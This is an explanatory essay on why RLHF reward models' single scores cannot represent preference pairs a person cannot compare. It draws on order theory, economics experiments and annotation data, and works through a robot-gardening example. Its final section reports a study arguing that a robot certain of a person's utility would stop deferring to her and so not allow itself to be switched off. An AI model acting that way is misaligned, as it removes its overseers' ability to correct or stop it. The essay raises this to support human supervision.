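# Why reward models cannot represent preorders over outcomes that unfold in time, and what extending them would require

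## What does the claim say, and what do its terms mean?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments. People compare pairs of outputs and pick the better one in each. A program uses many such comparisons to learn a function that assigns a number to any output, and further training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Early work applied RLHF to control problems and Atari games, and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. An output can be a paragraph of text or something that takes time, such as a robot's route through a building.

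An objection to RLHF comes from robot planning. In *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons* (May 2025), Rahmani and Fu write that most RLHF methods assume that a person's preference "is a total order and can be captured by a reward function", and that these methods "do not extend to learning a preorder over temporally evolving outcomes". The claim appears in their survey of earlier work, where it explains why they use a finite-state machine whose states carry partly ordered ranks, and the paper does not prove it. "Do not extend" could mean that nobody had extended the methods by 2025, which would be a gap in the literature, or that nobody can, which would be a limit of RLHF itself.

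### From comparisons to a policy

RLHF starts with comparisons. An annotator sees two responses to the same prompt, or two recordings of a robot, and marks the better one. The reward model is a function learned from these marks that gives each response one number. For language models, it is usually another language model with a small extra layer that turns the internal state at the end of the response into that number. The last step is policy optimisation, which adjusts the policy, the rule by which the system picks its next action or word. The system produces new outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the policy so that high scores become more frequent. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, counts an earlier stage as the first step, since a language model must be able to answer questions before anyone can usefully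 compare its answers, but the later steps are the same.

The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects the marks with the numbers. It assumes that each output x has a hidden score r(x), and that a person chooses x over y with probability

P(x chosen over y) = σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give x a 50% chance of winning, a one-point lead gives it 73%, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so, as Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities.

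Fitting the reward model means finding scores that make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible. Training does this by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over all pairs. This loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal and 0.13 when the chosen response scores two points higher. Some methods, of which direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the best known, adjust the policy directly from the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The objection still applies to them, because DPO relies on the same formula.

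A common way of coding preferences gives annotators no way to record that they cannot rank two options. *RENEW* (2026), a paper that uses preferences to repair a robot's model of its environment, describes this coding, in which 0 means the first option is better, 1 means the second is better, and 0.5 means the two are equally good.

### Preorders, complete and incomplete

Order theory defines all its preference terms using one relation, "at least as good as", written ≽. For any two outcomes x and y, whether x ≽ y and whether y ≽ x together determine how a person ranks them, if at all.

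| Is x ≽ y? | Is y ≽ x? | The person |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | strictly prefers x |
| no | yes | strictly prefers y |
| yes | yes | is indifferent between x and y |
| no | no | finds x and y incomparable |

A preorder is a relation of this kind that is reflexive and transitive. Reflexive means that every outcome is at least as good as itself, and transitive means that x ≽ y and y ≽ z together imply x ≽ z. A preorder can still have incomparable pairs, as in the last row of the table. A complete preorder also requires x ≽ y or y ≽ x, or both, for every pair, so it allows ties but no incomparable pairs.

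Strictly speaking, a total order also forbids ties. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (2023) calls this extra condition antisymmetry, meaning that x ≽ y and y ≽ x both hold only when x and y are the same. Reward models do not meet it, since two different responses can receive the same score. So Rahmani and Fu's "total order" must mean a complete preorder, and elsewhere in their paper they explain the term as a preference under which any two outcomes can be compared.

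Von Neumann and Morgenstern gave the standard argument that a rational person's choices follow a numerical utility, but they questioned the completeness axiom, which requires that people can rank every pair of options, as Drago, Mussi and colleagues recall in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026). Robert Aumann argued in 1962 that forcing a decision on someone who cannot choose violates that person's rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that in many everyday cases people neither have nor need complete preferences.

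### A garden with four goals

A trajectory is one complete sequence of states and actions, or of events. A temporal goal is a condition on how a trajectory unfolds, so it picks out the set of trajectories that meet it. Rahmani and Fu illustrate both with an example from an earlier paper by Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu (2024), *Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments*. Bob grows tulips, daisies and orchids, and a bee robot pollinates them. The robot has a small battery, cannot pollinate in the rain, and has to stay put when it meets a bird until the bird leaves. It therefore may not finish the job, and Bob distinguishes four ways its work might turn out.

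| Goal | Condition | A trajectory that meets it | Place in Bob's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | tulips first, then at least one other type | tulips, daisies | best |
| p2 | two types, starting with daisies or orchids | daisies, tulips | between p1 and p4, incomparable with p3 |
| p3 | only tulips | tulips | between p1 and p4, incomparable with p2 |
| p4 | nothing, or only daisies, or only orchids | daisies | worst |

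The 2024 paper writes these goals in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences. Goal p1 becomes (¬d ∧ ¬o) U (t ∧ ○◇(d ∨ o)). This means that the robot pollinates no daisies (d) or orchids (o) until (U) a moment when it pollinates tulips (t), after which (○) it eventually (◇) pollinates daisies or orchids.

Every sequence of pollinated flowers falls under exactly one of the four goals, so Bob's order over goals also orders the trajectories. The example contains both indifference and incomparability. Bob is indifferent between a run in which the robot pollinates only daisies and one in which it pollinates nothing, since both fall under p4. He finds p2 and p3 incomparable, meaning that he neither prefers one to the other nor considers them equally good, perhaps because each has an advantage. Tulips have the shortest life, which favors p3, where the robot pollinates only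 tulips. Goal p2 covers more of the garden, but the robot pollinates the tulips late or not at all.

"Temporally evolving" describes the outcomes in this example, each of which is a sequence that takes time to happen. Bob's order over the four goals stays the same from the robot's first flower to its last. Preferences that change over weeks or years are a separate problem.

### Unasked questions and noisy answers

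An incomparable pair is different from a pair that nobody has asked about. Suppose Bob has said only that he prefers p1 to p2 and p2 to p4. By transitivity, he also prefers p1 to p4. Nobody has asked him how p3 compares with p1 or p4, but he could answer both questions. If somebody asked him about p2 and p3, he would decline to rank them, and further questions wouldn't produce a ranking because the two are incomparable under his preferences.

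Rahmani and Fu's data format distinguishes incomparable pairs from pairs that have not been compared. They label a comparison 1 for a strict preference, 0 for indifference or ⊥ for incomparability, and leave a pair unlabeled if the sample does not compare it. A reward model does not make this distinction, because it returns a number for every output, including outputs unlike any that an annotator has seen. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, warns that the comparisons do not fully determine these scores outside the range of the data.

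Noise is harder to distinguish from incomparability. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an annotator whose score for x is one point higher than for y will still pick y about 27% of the time. If the same annotator answers often enough, the majority of the answers will reveal the preference. When a pair is incomparable, the annotator has no preference between the two options, but the answers can look much the same. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, consider a person who has to choose between options that are incomparable to her. She may choose at random, and so choose differently when she sees the same pair again. They prove that she will then appear irrational to a machine learning from her choices, although her only difficulty was that the procedure gave her no way to decline.

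Answers can also vary for other reasons. *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation and stochastic choice* (Ok and Tserenjigmid, 2022) proposes methods for identifying three causes: indifference, indecisiveness, and experimentation, which means occasionally trying an option other than the best one. But *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) notes that it is not obvious how choice data could separate indifference from indecision. So a high rate of reversals in a preference dataset is weak evidence of incomparability. A low rate is also weak evidence against it, because Bob, under pressure to choose, might pick p2 every time out of habit.

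Drago and colleagues note that even an explicit "I can't compare these" can come from missing information, an ambiguous question or a lapse of reason, as well as from a real conflict between things the person values, such as speed and safety in a self-driving car. Rahmani and colleagues also list time pressure and limited information as sources of incomplete preferences. More time might help a person compare options in such cases, but it wouldn't help if the options lack a common basis of comparison.

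*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) discusses two other well-known problems with the Bradley–Terry model. The first is that people sometimes choose in a circle, picking A over B, B over C and C over A. These choices are not transitive, so they do not form a preorder. The second is that different annotators want different things, though each may still have a complete ranking. A method that handles either problem may still have no way to represent a pair that one person cannot rank.

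### Three claims in one sentence

Rahmani and Fu's remark combines three claims, and any one of them could be true while the others are false.

One claim is that a single number cannot represent incomparability. This does not depend on whether outcomes unfold in time. If Bob found two bouquets on a table incomparable, scoring each bouquet would present the same problem as scoring each trajectory. The claim belongs to order theory, so no amount of data could make it true or false.

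A separate claim is that rewards added up along a trajectory cannot express some preferences about sequence, and it could hold even for a person who can rank everything. Much of reinforcement learning adds up a Markov reward, which depends only on the state and action at the current step. Suppose Bob decides that he prefers p2 to p3. Scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for whole trajectories now reproduce his order exactly. Reproducing it with rewards for single steps is harder, because "tulips, daisies" and "daisies, tulips" contain the same two events and Bob prefers the former. According to *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022), the classical axioms of rational choice permit any ranking of trajectories, but a step-by-step reward requires an additional axiom. The standard reward model for a language model scores the finished response once, so this limit does not apply to it in the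 same way as to a robot that collects reward at every step.

The last claim is that the usual fitting procedure cannot learn preferences of this kind from comparisons. This could be true even if somebody supplied a representation with room for incomparable pairs, because annotators who can only pick a winner or declare a tie leave no record of which pairs they could not rank. But in July 2026, fourteen months after Rahmani and Fu published, Drago and colleagues published a procedure that lets the expert give any of four answers about two trajectories, including that they are incomparable, and replaces the single score in the Bradley–Terry model with several. The 2025 remark still seems right about common practice to the extent that practice offers no fourth answer, but the claim that nobody can extend these methods has become much harder to defend.

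## Why can a single score not represent outcomes that a person cannot compare?

A single score cannot represent incomparability because, of any two real numbers, one is at least as large as the other. A score r represents a preference relation if, for every pair of outcomes x and y, x ≽ y holds exactly when r(x) ≥ r(y). Drago, Mussi and Metelli, in *A Theoretical Perspective on Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback*, call such a score compatible with the relation, and they define compatibility for single scores only for complete preorders. Suppose that some score did represent Bob's preferences over the garden. Then either r(p2) ≥ r(p3), and Bob must find p2 at least as good as p3, or r(p3) ≥ r(p2), and he must find p3 at least as good as p2. But he finds the two incomparable, so neither is true, and no such score exists.

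Any score produces a complete preorder over outcomes, because the relation ≥ on real numbers is reflexive, transitive and complete. A single incomparable pair therefore rules out an exact representation, even if the person can rank every other pair.

Neither extra data nor a larger network helps. A larger network can compute more functions from outputs to numbers, but the proof covers every such function.

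The proof assumes that a higher number means a better outcome. Without that assumption, a programmer could pack two scores into one number, writing 3.07 for an outcome that scores 3 on one scale and 7 on the other, and unpack them before each comparison, but this method would still compare outcomes using two scores. If training simply pushed the packed number up, one extra point on the first scale would outweigh any gain on the second.

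### What a score can preserve

A weaker kind of representation always exists when the set of outcomes is finite. It requires only that x ≻ y (x is strictly preferred to y) implies r(x) > r(y), and that indifference implies equal scores. These implications run only one way, so r(x) > r(y) does not imply that the person prefers x to y.

Counting gives one such score. Let r(x) be the number of outcomes, including x, that x is at least as good as. If x ≽ y, then by transitivity x is at least as good as everything that y is at least as good as, so r(x) ≥ r(y). If the preference is strict, the count for x includes x but the count for y does not, so r(x) > r(y). In the garden, p1 is at least as good as all four goals, p2 is at least as good as only itself and p4, the same is true of p3, and p4 is at least as good as only itself. The scores for p1 through p4 are therefore 4, 2, 2 and 1.

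This particular score has a tie between p2 and p3, but other scores also satisfy the one-way condition. There are three possible rankings.

| Scores for p1, p2, p3, p4 | Resulting order of p2 and p3 | Someone else with the same scores |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | p2 above p3 | a gardener who puts covering more of the garden first |
| 3, 1, 2, 0 | p3 above p2 | a gardener who puts the short-lived tulips first |
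| 3, 1, 1, 0 | tied | a gardener who considers the two equally good |

Each row keeps Bob's strict preferences, with p1 at the top and p4 at the bottom, but adds a comparison between p2 and p3 that Bob doesn't make. The first two rows are linear extensions, which are complete rankings that keep the strict preferences and order the incomparable pairs arbitrarily.

Nobody can recover Bob's preorder from any of these scores. The gardener in the last column has a complete ranking, which the score represents exactly, but the same numbers also fit Bob's preferences. A procedure that uses only the numbers must therefore give the same answer for both people, and that answer is wrong for at least one of them. A score for Bob also adds comparisons he did not make, and the number of ways to add them grows quickly with the number of pairs he cannot compare. For example, ten mutually incomparable outcomes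 have 10! = 3,628,800 possible rankings without ties.

A score also adds distances between outcomes. Drago and colleagues point out in the same paper that preferences specify only whether one trajectory is better than another, while a utility has to encode how much better it is.

A one-way score is good enough for some purposes. If an agent picks the highest-scoring outcome from a list, nothing else on the list can be strictly preferred to it, because anything strictly preferred would have a higher score. So a robot that maximised any of the three scores over the four goals would choose p1, and if p1 were impossible it would choose p2 or p3, as Bob would want. But a one-way score does not preserve the fact that Bob had no preference between p2 and p3, which would matter to anyone deciding whether to ask him.

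### Why a tie is not enough

Tied scores wrongly treat incomparable outcomes as equally good, even though they favor neither one. When a person can't rank outcomes A and B, the small-improvement test compares B with A+, a slightly improved version of A. If A and B were equally good, A+ would have to be better than B, but very often the person still can't rank A+ against B.

Suppose that Bob also cares a little about how many tulips the robot pollinates. Let A be a run with nine tulips and no other flowers, A+ the same run with ten tulips, and B a run that meets p2. Bob prefers A+ to A, but he can't rank either against B. These preferences form a valid preorder. If we set r(A) = r(B) = 1, then r(A+) must be greater than 1, so the score ranks A+ above B even though Bob can't compare them. If we set r(B) = r(A+) instead, the score ranks B above A. Since r(B) can't equal both r(A) and r(A+),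 the score must turn at least one of the two incomparable pairs into a strict preference.

A possible repair is to treat outcomes with close scores as incomparable. Under this rule, x counts as better than y only if r(x) − r(y) is at least 1, and a smaller gap in either direction means the two are incomparable. With scores of 0 for nine tulips, 1 for ten and 0.5 for B, the rule gives the right answer on all three pairs. But suppose that Bob prefers eleven tulips to ten, and still can't rank eleven against B. The score for eleven must then be at least 2. B's score would have to be less than 1 away from the scores for both nine and eleven, which is impossible because those two scores are at least 2 apart. No other choice of scores or margin avoids the problem. The repair also leaves no way to record indifference, because every small gap counts as incomparability.

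### Completeness as an assumption

*Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (Nielsen and Rigotti, 2022) opens with a quotation in which von Neumann and Morgenstern express doubts about completeness. They concede that it may be more realistic to allow for someone who can neither state a preference between options nor call them equally desirable.

Drago and colleagues credit Gérard Debreu with showing that a scalar utility can represent a total order. In 1954, Debreu worked out what other conditions a complete preorder must meet to have such a utility. Every complete preorder on a finite or countable set has one, but some on larger sets do not. The standard example ranks points in the plane by their first coordinate and uses the second only to break ties. A utility would need a separate interval of numbers for each value of the first coordinate, and there are too many such values for the intervals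 to fit on the real line without overlapping. Debreu's continuity conditions exclude such cases.

The difficulty with large sets doesn't arise for text, because the finite texts that a language model could write with a fixed vocabulary form a countable set. So do finite sequences of events drawn from a finite list. If a person's preferences over them were transitive and complete, some score for whole outputs would represent those preferences exactly. RLHF therefore depends heavily on the assumption that preferences are complete.

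In his 1962 paper, Aumann dropped the completeness axiom. He granted that other axioms also describe real life inaccurately, but found completeness "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint" (quoted in Cettolin and Riedl, 2015, *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*). Defenders of completeness also make a normative argument, the money pump, in which a person who cannot compare some outcomes makes a series of trades that leaves her worse off. Aumann showed that, under suitable conditions, a utility for lotteries still exists without completeness, but it is a one-way utility of the kind described above. Later economists replaced this single utility with a set of utilities.

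### Incomparable, on a par, or merely unclear

Philosophers disagree about what is happening when a person can't rank two options. They mostly discuss which option is better rather than which one a person prefers, but the two problems have the same structure.

Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), calls two options incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they are not equal in value. He treats the small-improvement pattern as the mark of such cases. In one of his examples, a person could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. A slightly better legal career is better than the original one, but it needn't be better than the career in music. Raz thinks there is no ranking of the two careers to discover, and the person can reasonably choose either. He also thinks that valuing certain things includes refusing to compare them with some others, so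 someone who would weigh a friend against a sum of money has misunderstood friendship.

Ruth Chang agrees that one such option is neither better than, worse than nor equal to the other, but denies that they are incomparable. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), she argues that they stand in a fourth relation, being on a par. To show that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable in creativity, she imagines a series of painters, each slightly better than the last, that starts with a very bad one and ends with Michelangelo. Mozart is clearly more creative than the first painter, so those two are comparable. Chang holds that one small improvement can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo too. Critics answer that this argument has the same form as the ancient puzzle about the heap of sand, in which a series of harmless-looking steps leads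 to a false conclusion. Chang replies that hard comparisons differ from borderline cases of a vague word because we can't settle them just by deciding how to use the word.

Other philosophers keep only the three ordinary relations of better, worse and equally good. Donald Regan argued in a 1997 essay that all values can be ranked against each other, so people who hesitate do so out of ignorance. John Broome, in *Is Incommensurability Vagueness?* (1997), proposes that "better than" is vague. There may be no fact about whether the lawyer's life is better than the clarinettist's, just as there may be no fact about whether a man is bald. Each way of making "better" precise could still rank the two lives.

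The small-improvement test rules out a known tie, but a person who is unsure of her ranking could show the same pattern as a person who has none. Similarly, someone looking at two distant towers may be unable to say which is taller, even after one is raised by a brick. The towers still have definite heights, which a single number for each would represent.

The difference between Raz and Chang matters less for a reward model than it does in philosophy, because a score allows only three results (higher, lower or equal) and so can't represent either Raz's incomparability or Chang's parity. If Broome is right, assigning scores means choosing one precise version of a vague ranking, which is the same arbitrary step as choosing a linear extension. Only the ignorance view implies that there is a correct complete ranking for scores to match, and even then annotators can't report the part they don't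 know.

### Looking for incomplete preferences in behavior

A person's choices alone don't easily reveal whether their preferences are incomplete. Danan (2005) explains in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness* that an indecisive person who has to choose between x and y will pick one of them, and a person with complete preferences could have picked the same one.

In 2006, Kfir Eliaz and Efe Ok proposed a way around this that turns the small-improvement test into a test of behavior. Their test uses every option a person would accept from each menu. Offered nine tulips or B, Bob would accept either. Offered nine tulips, ten tulips or B, he would accept ten tulips or B but not nine. A person who was indifferent between nine tulips and B would never do this, because if she accepted one of them from a menu that contained both, she would also accept the other. Standard choice theory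 has an axiom that forbids Bob's pattern, and Eliaz and Ok weaken it just enough to permit it. They define a person as indifferent between two options if swapping one for the other never affects how she chooses, and as indecisive if she would accept either but some third option exposes a difference. The test is hard to apply in practice because it requires knowing every option a person would accept, and one observed choice shows only one.

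Experimenters have mostly given people a way to avoid choosing. In *Are preferences complete?*, Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) asked participants to compare a sure gain with a lottery that paid one of two amounts with equal probability. Participants could commit to one option in the first session or postpone the choice to a second. To rule out indifference about when to choose, the experimenters added a small gain for committing at once and checked whether people still preferred to wait. Enough of them did for Danan and Ziegelmeyer to conclude that preferences are significantly incomplete, and Danan reports that the measured indecisiveness was stable across lotteries of different riskiness. This conclusion depends on the assumption that people postpone exactly when they are indecisive. Cettolin and Riedl object to that assumption, and a person might well give up a small gain to keep her options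 open for other reasons.

In their own experiment, participants at Maastricht University saw a list of 21 choices between two urns of 100 balls, and won €15 if a ball of their chosen color came out. Participants knew the first urn's contents, which changed by five balls from one choice to the next, from all red to all black. The second urn stayed the same throughout, and nobody in the room knew its mixture. For each choice, participants could pick either urn or a middle option labeled "I am indifferent between the two urns", which left the decision to a fair random device.

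This design contains a small-improvement test. A person who considers the unknown urn exactly as good as a 40% chance of winning should prefer a 45% chance to the unknown urn, so she should use the middle option at most once. Of the 35 participants whose answers Cettolin and Riedl analysed, 23% never used it, 29% used it once and 48% used it at least twice. Of those who used it at least twice, 83% used it in consecutive rows, as we would expect if they could not compare the unknown urn with a whole range of known chances.

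Cettolin and Riedl then tested other explanations. When a sure €7.50 replaced the unknown urn, 90% of participants used the middle option at most once, which suggests that carelessness or an inability to detect small differences doesn't explain its repeated use. Separate lottery choices showed that only 3 of the 17 repeat users reacted so weakly to changes in probability that neighboring rows might have felt the same to them. In another version, the prize on the unknown urn rose to €20. About 60% of participants used the middle option at least twice, and its use shifted toward higher known chances of winning, as the incomplete-preference account predicts. The account also predicts that people would use the option more often. Average use rose from 2.1 to 2.6 times, but the increase was not statistically significant.

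The samples were small. Cettolin and Riedl excluded 20 of the original 55 participants for choosing a plainly inferior option at the ends of the list, though they report qualitatively the same results with those participants included. A more serious problem is that someone with complete preferences might like the coin toss for its own sake, or use it as a hedge against the unknown urn. The published version, *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2019), adds an experiment to separate such people from those with incomplete preferences. Nielsen and Rigotti summarise the conclusion as incompleteness explaining some of the randomising and a taste for randomising explaining the rest.

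### How common is it?

Nielsen and Rigotti asked a main sample of 639 Americans, recruited online, to compare gambles such as one that paid $2 if a dictionary's word of the day was a verb and $14 if it wasn't. Participants could answer that the first gamble ranks higher, that the second ranks higher, that they rank exactly the same, or "I don't know how I rank" them. They learned that an algorithm would estimate their tastes from their answers and use the estimate to choose a gamble for them. The algorithm would ignore any comparison they marked "don't know", so they had a reason to give that answer when a guess would make the estimate less accurate.

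Thirty-nine percent of people answered "don't know" at least once, but they did so rarely, in 3.3 of 50 comparisons on average. The answer accounted for about 3% of all comparisons. People seem to have distinguished it from indifference. When a gamble appeared against itself, 93% ranked the two the same and less than 1% answered "don't know". They tended to call gambles with similar payoffs equal, and to answer "don't know" when the payoffs were far apart.

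On the ignorance view, people might fail to rank two gambles because they don't know how likely the word is to be a verb. Nielsen and Rigotti repeated the experiment with new participants and told them the probability, and 37% still answered "don't know" at least once. Uncertainty about the event therefore explains little of the result. Participants may still have been unsure of their own tastes, since a person with a hidden ranking and a person with none could both answer "I don't know how I rank these". Missing information can also produce the answer. In a further group of 200, where some comparisons hid the payoffs or obscured them with arithmetic, 76% used it at least once.

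The main participants also answered the same questions with only the first two answers available. In 14% of the cases where they stated a strict preference in the four-answer version, they chose the other gamble in the two-answer version. These reversals were more common on questions that other people more often marked "don't know", with correlations of 0.83 and 0.80 for the two sets of questions. If every reversal reflects a pair of gambles that the person could not compare, 98% of participants had incomplete preferences. That assumption is generous, because mistakes and changes of mind also cause reversals, as Nielsen and Rigotti acknowledge. Violations of transitivity give more modest support. They made up 4.0% of the two-answer choices, compared with 1.7% of strict preferences in the four-answer version, or 3.3% if violations involving indifference are included.

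*Choice, deferral, and consistency*, by Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, reports an experiment in which one group had to choose among real headsets and another could pay a small cost to defer. According to Nielsen and Rigotti, 35% of those who could defer did so. The group that could defer generally made more consistent choices than the group that had to choose, and a model with incomplete preferences explained its behavior better than standard rational choice did.

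Estimates of how many people have incomplete preferences depend heavily on the method. In the studies that Nielsen and Rigotti review, the share ranges from about 10% to 87%. The 10% figure comes from experiments in the 1980s where the experimenter chose for anyone who answered "I do not know", which discouraged that answer among people who cared about the result. The 87% figure comes from a 2015 experiment where people could mark themselves as unsure but still had to say where their preference switched, so they gave up almost nothing by saying they were unsure.

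Nielsen and Rigotti think that forced choices between simple money gambles probably approximate people's tastes fairly well, since incomparable pairs are so rare. They expect such pairs to be more common when the options differ in several respects. Bob's garden runs differ in which flowers the robot pollinates, how many and in what order, so 3% may be far too low for such outcomes, but we can't work out by how much from experiments on gambles and headsets.

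## What does reward-model training do with pairs that people cannot rank?

When a person can't rank two outcomes, the reward model still gives each a score. Those scores depend on whether the annotator had to pick a winner anyway, the training program recorded a tie, or the program discarded the pair.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used two of these treatments. They trained simulated robots and Atari players from people's comparisons of video clips one to two seconds long. A person could prefer either clip, call the two equally good, or say they could not compare them. The program stored a preference as a target of 1 for the chosen clip and 0 for the other, and "equally good" as one half for each. It left pairs that people could not compare out of the database, so the reward model was never trained on those answers.

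Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. This assumption fits lapses of attention, which can happen on any pair, but not incomparability, which leads people to answer at random only on the pairs they cannot compare. Drago and colleagues, whose own model keeps incomparability as a fourth label, say that practical methods still discard such pairs without determining whether the annotator was confused or saw a real conflict.

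### The answers that annotators can give

In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his course on RLHF, Lambert contrasts two rating scales for language models. Anthropic's early work on Claude used an eight-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with no midpoint, so annotators had to favor one response. A five-point scale in the style of LMArena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, has a tie in the middle. Neither scale has an option for "I can't compare these". Lambert says almost all developers then reduce each rating to a chosen and a rejected response, the form the usual Bradley–Terry loss requires. A tie has no chosen response, so developers have to discard it or count it as a preference for one side.

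Tie rates vary widely even among people doing the same kind of work. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), individual experts' tie rates in aesthetic comparisons ranged from 0% to 25.7%. Those who declared more ties agreed less with the consensus ranking. The paper attributes this to excessive ties hiding real differences in quality, but the correlation would also appear if some experts declined to rank pairs that others ranked by habit.

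Three annotators in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) labeled 100 pairs as "A is better", "B is better", "both are equally good" or "both are equally bad". They used one of the two tie labels for 41%, 48% and 53% of the pairs. These figures probably overstate how often ties arise naturally, because the reference labels split 30, 30, 20 and 20, which suggests that someone deliberately balanced the set. All three annotators agreed on 70 pairs and gave three different labels for only 5. The labels did not let them report that each option was better in a different respect.

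Annotators agree much less on some other tasks. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judging which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed with each other 56% of the time, and Krippendorff's α was 0.118 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Quite different situations could produce the 56%. If every pair had a mild favorite that each person picked with probability 0.67, two people would agree about 56% of the time, since 0.67² + 0.33² ≈ 0.56. The same rate would result if 12% of the pairs had an obvious winner and everyone flipped a coin on the other 88%. Incomparability might explain the coin flips in the second case, but it plays no part in the first.

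AI annotators agree with each other more often than people do. *TaP*, a system for generating preference data, offers the options "Response A Win", "Response B Win" and "Tie". *TaP* (2025) reports agreement above 90% between language models on 300 sampled pairs, well above the agreement between people. High agreement doesn't necessarily mean that the pairs can be ranked, because two language models with similar training could settle an unrankable pair in the same arbitrary way.

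Most datasets don't contain enough information to study the question. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) noted that the vast majority either had a single rater per comparison or included only the combined result. If three raters choose between two responses by flipping coins, at least two will choose the same response, and a dataset that records only the majority choice will list that response as preferred.

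### A forced choice, worked through

Suppose many annotators share Bob's preferences over the three garden runs from the small-improvement test: A+ (ten tulips), A (nine tulips) and B (a run that meets p2). They choose A+ over A in 90% of comparisons. They can't rank B against either, so when forced to choose they pick at random, and both pairs split evenly. All three pairs appear equally often.

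No scores can reproduce these percentages, so training has to compromise between them. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that x beats y are e^(r(x) − r(y)). The odds that A+ beats A must therefore equal the odds that A+ beats B multiplied by the odds that B beats A. The even splits make that product 1 × 1 = 1, but annotators preferred A+ to A by 9 to 1.

Since only differences between scores matter, we can set r(B) = 0. The data treat A+ and A as mirror images on either side of B, so r(A+) = s and r(A) = −s for some number s. The loss, summed over the three pairs, is

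L(s) = −0.9 log σ(2s) − 0.1 log σ(−2s) − log σ(s) − log σ(−s).

Setting its derivative to zero gives

σ(2s) + σ(s) = 1.4.

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for A+ when it is compared once with each rival, and the right side is the actual number, 0.9 + 0.5. The solution is s ≈ 0.58, since σ(1.15) ≈ 0.76 and σ(0.58) ≈ 0.64, which add up to 1.4.

| Comparison | Annotators choose the first | Fitted model predicts |
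|---|---|---|
| A+ against A | 90% | 76% |
| A+ against B | 50% | 64% |
| B against A | 50% | 64% |

The fitted model understates the one preference that the annotators have and adds two that they don't have.

Policy optimisation magnifies the error. RLHF usually maximises the expected score minus a penalty, β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from a reference policy (normally the language model before this stage of training). The best policy for this objective gives each output a probability proportional to

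π_ref(x) · e^(r(x)/β).

If the reference policy makes the three runs equally likely and β = 0.1, the ratio of A+ to B is e^(0.576/0.1) ≈ 317. Chen and colleagues write this ratio as (α/(1 − α))^(1/β) times the reference ratio, where α is the share of raters who prefer the first output. Using the fitted model's 64% for α gives (0.64/0.36)^10 ≈ 315, which differs only because of rounding. With the annotators' actual 50%, the ratio would be 1.

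A+ has an advantage over B only because the data include A, though Bob might not object to getting A+, since there is nothing on the list he prefers to it. If we replace A with B−, a slightly worse version of B, the same calculation puts B 0.58 above A+, and the optimal policy favors B by about 300 to 1, although Bob still can't rank the two. The frequency of each comparison also matters. If the pairs involving B in the original data were ten times as common as the comparison of A+ with A, s would fall to about 0.13 and the ratio to about 4 to 1. So whoever assembles the dataset decides which of two incomparable outcomes the system produces, probably without knowing it.

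Actual training falls well short of this optimum. Chen and colleagues measured how often four chat models gave the preferred response in a pair a higher probability than the rejected one. On one standard dataset, the figure was 40% to 54%, depending on the model and on whether they corrected for length. Perfect optimisation would typically have reached 73% to 99%. The objective therefore rewards a ratio of 300 to 1, but a real system might never reach it.

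### How forced choices look to the learner

The proof by Benavoli and colleagues that forced choices can make a person look irrational starts from a woman who judges options by two utilities, ν1 and ν2, and can't rank x against y when each is ahead on one of them. If she has to choose, she puts a weight w on the first utility and 1 − w on the second. The weight varies a little from one choice to the next around an average, t. Let Δ1 and Δ2 be x's lead over y on the two utilities. She picks x when

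wΔ1 + (1 − w)Δ2 > 0.

If w is roughly normal with standard deviation τ, the left side has mean tΔ1 + (1 − t)Δ2 and standard deviation τ|Δ1 − Δ2|. So she picks x with probability of about

Φ( (tΔ1 + (1 − t)Δ2) / (τ|Δ1 − Δ2|) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which has nearly the same S-shape as σ.

With t = 0.5 and τ = 0.1, she always picks x if it leads by 0.1 on both utilities, because changing the weights makes no difference. If x leads by 2 on the first utility and trails by 1.8 on the second, the average lead is still 0.1, but she picks x only about 60% of the time. Except that the amount of noise varies, the formula is the same as for a person with a single utility who makes random mistakes, whom Benavoli and colleagues call bounded-rational.

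The result depends on the weight varying between choices, though they argue that other ways of settling a forced choice have the same effect. If she used the same weight every time, she would never reverse herself, and her choices would look like those of someone with a complete ranking. Concluding that she has one would also be wrong, and the error would be harder to notice because a single score would fit the data without noise.

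Benavoli and colleagues use the result to argue that forced choices can weaken human supervision. In their assistance game, a robot that tries to maximise a person's utility can act at once, do nothing, or defer to her, which lets her switch it off. If the robot is certain of her utility and her choices look error-prone, deferring is never optimal, because her decision could only add mistakes. When she can say that options are incomparable, she no longer looks error-prone, and neither acting at once nor doing nothing dominates deferring.

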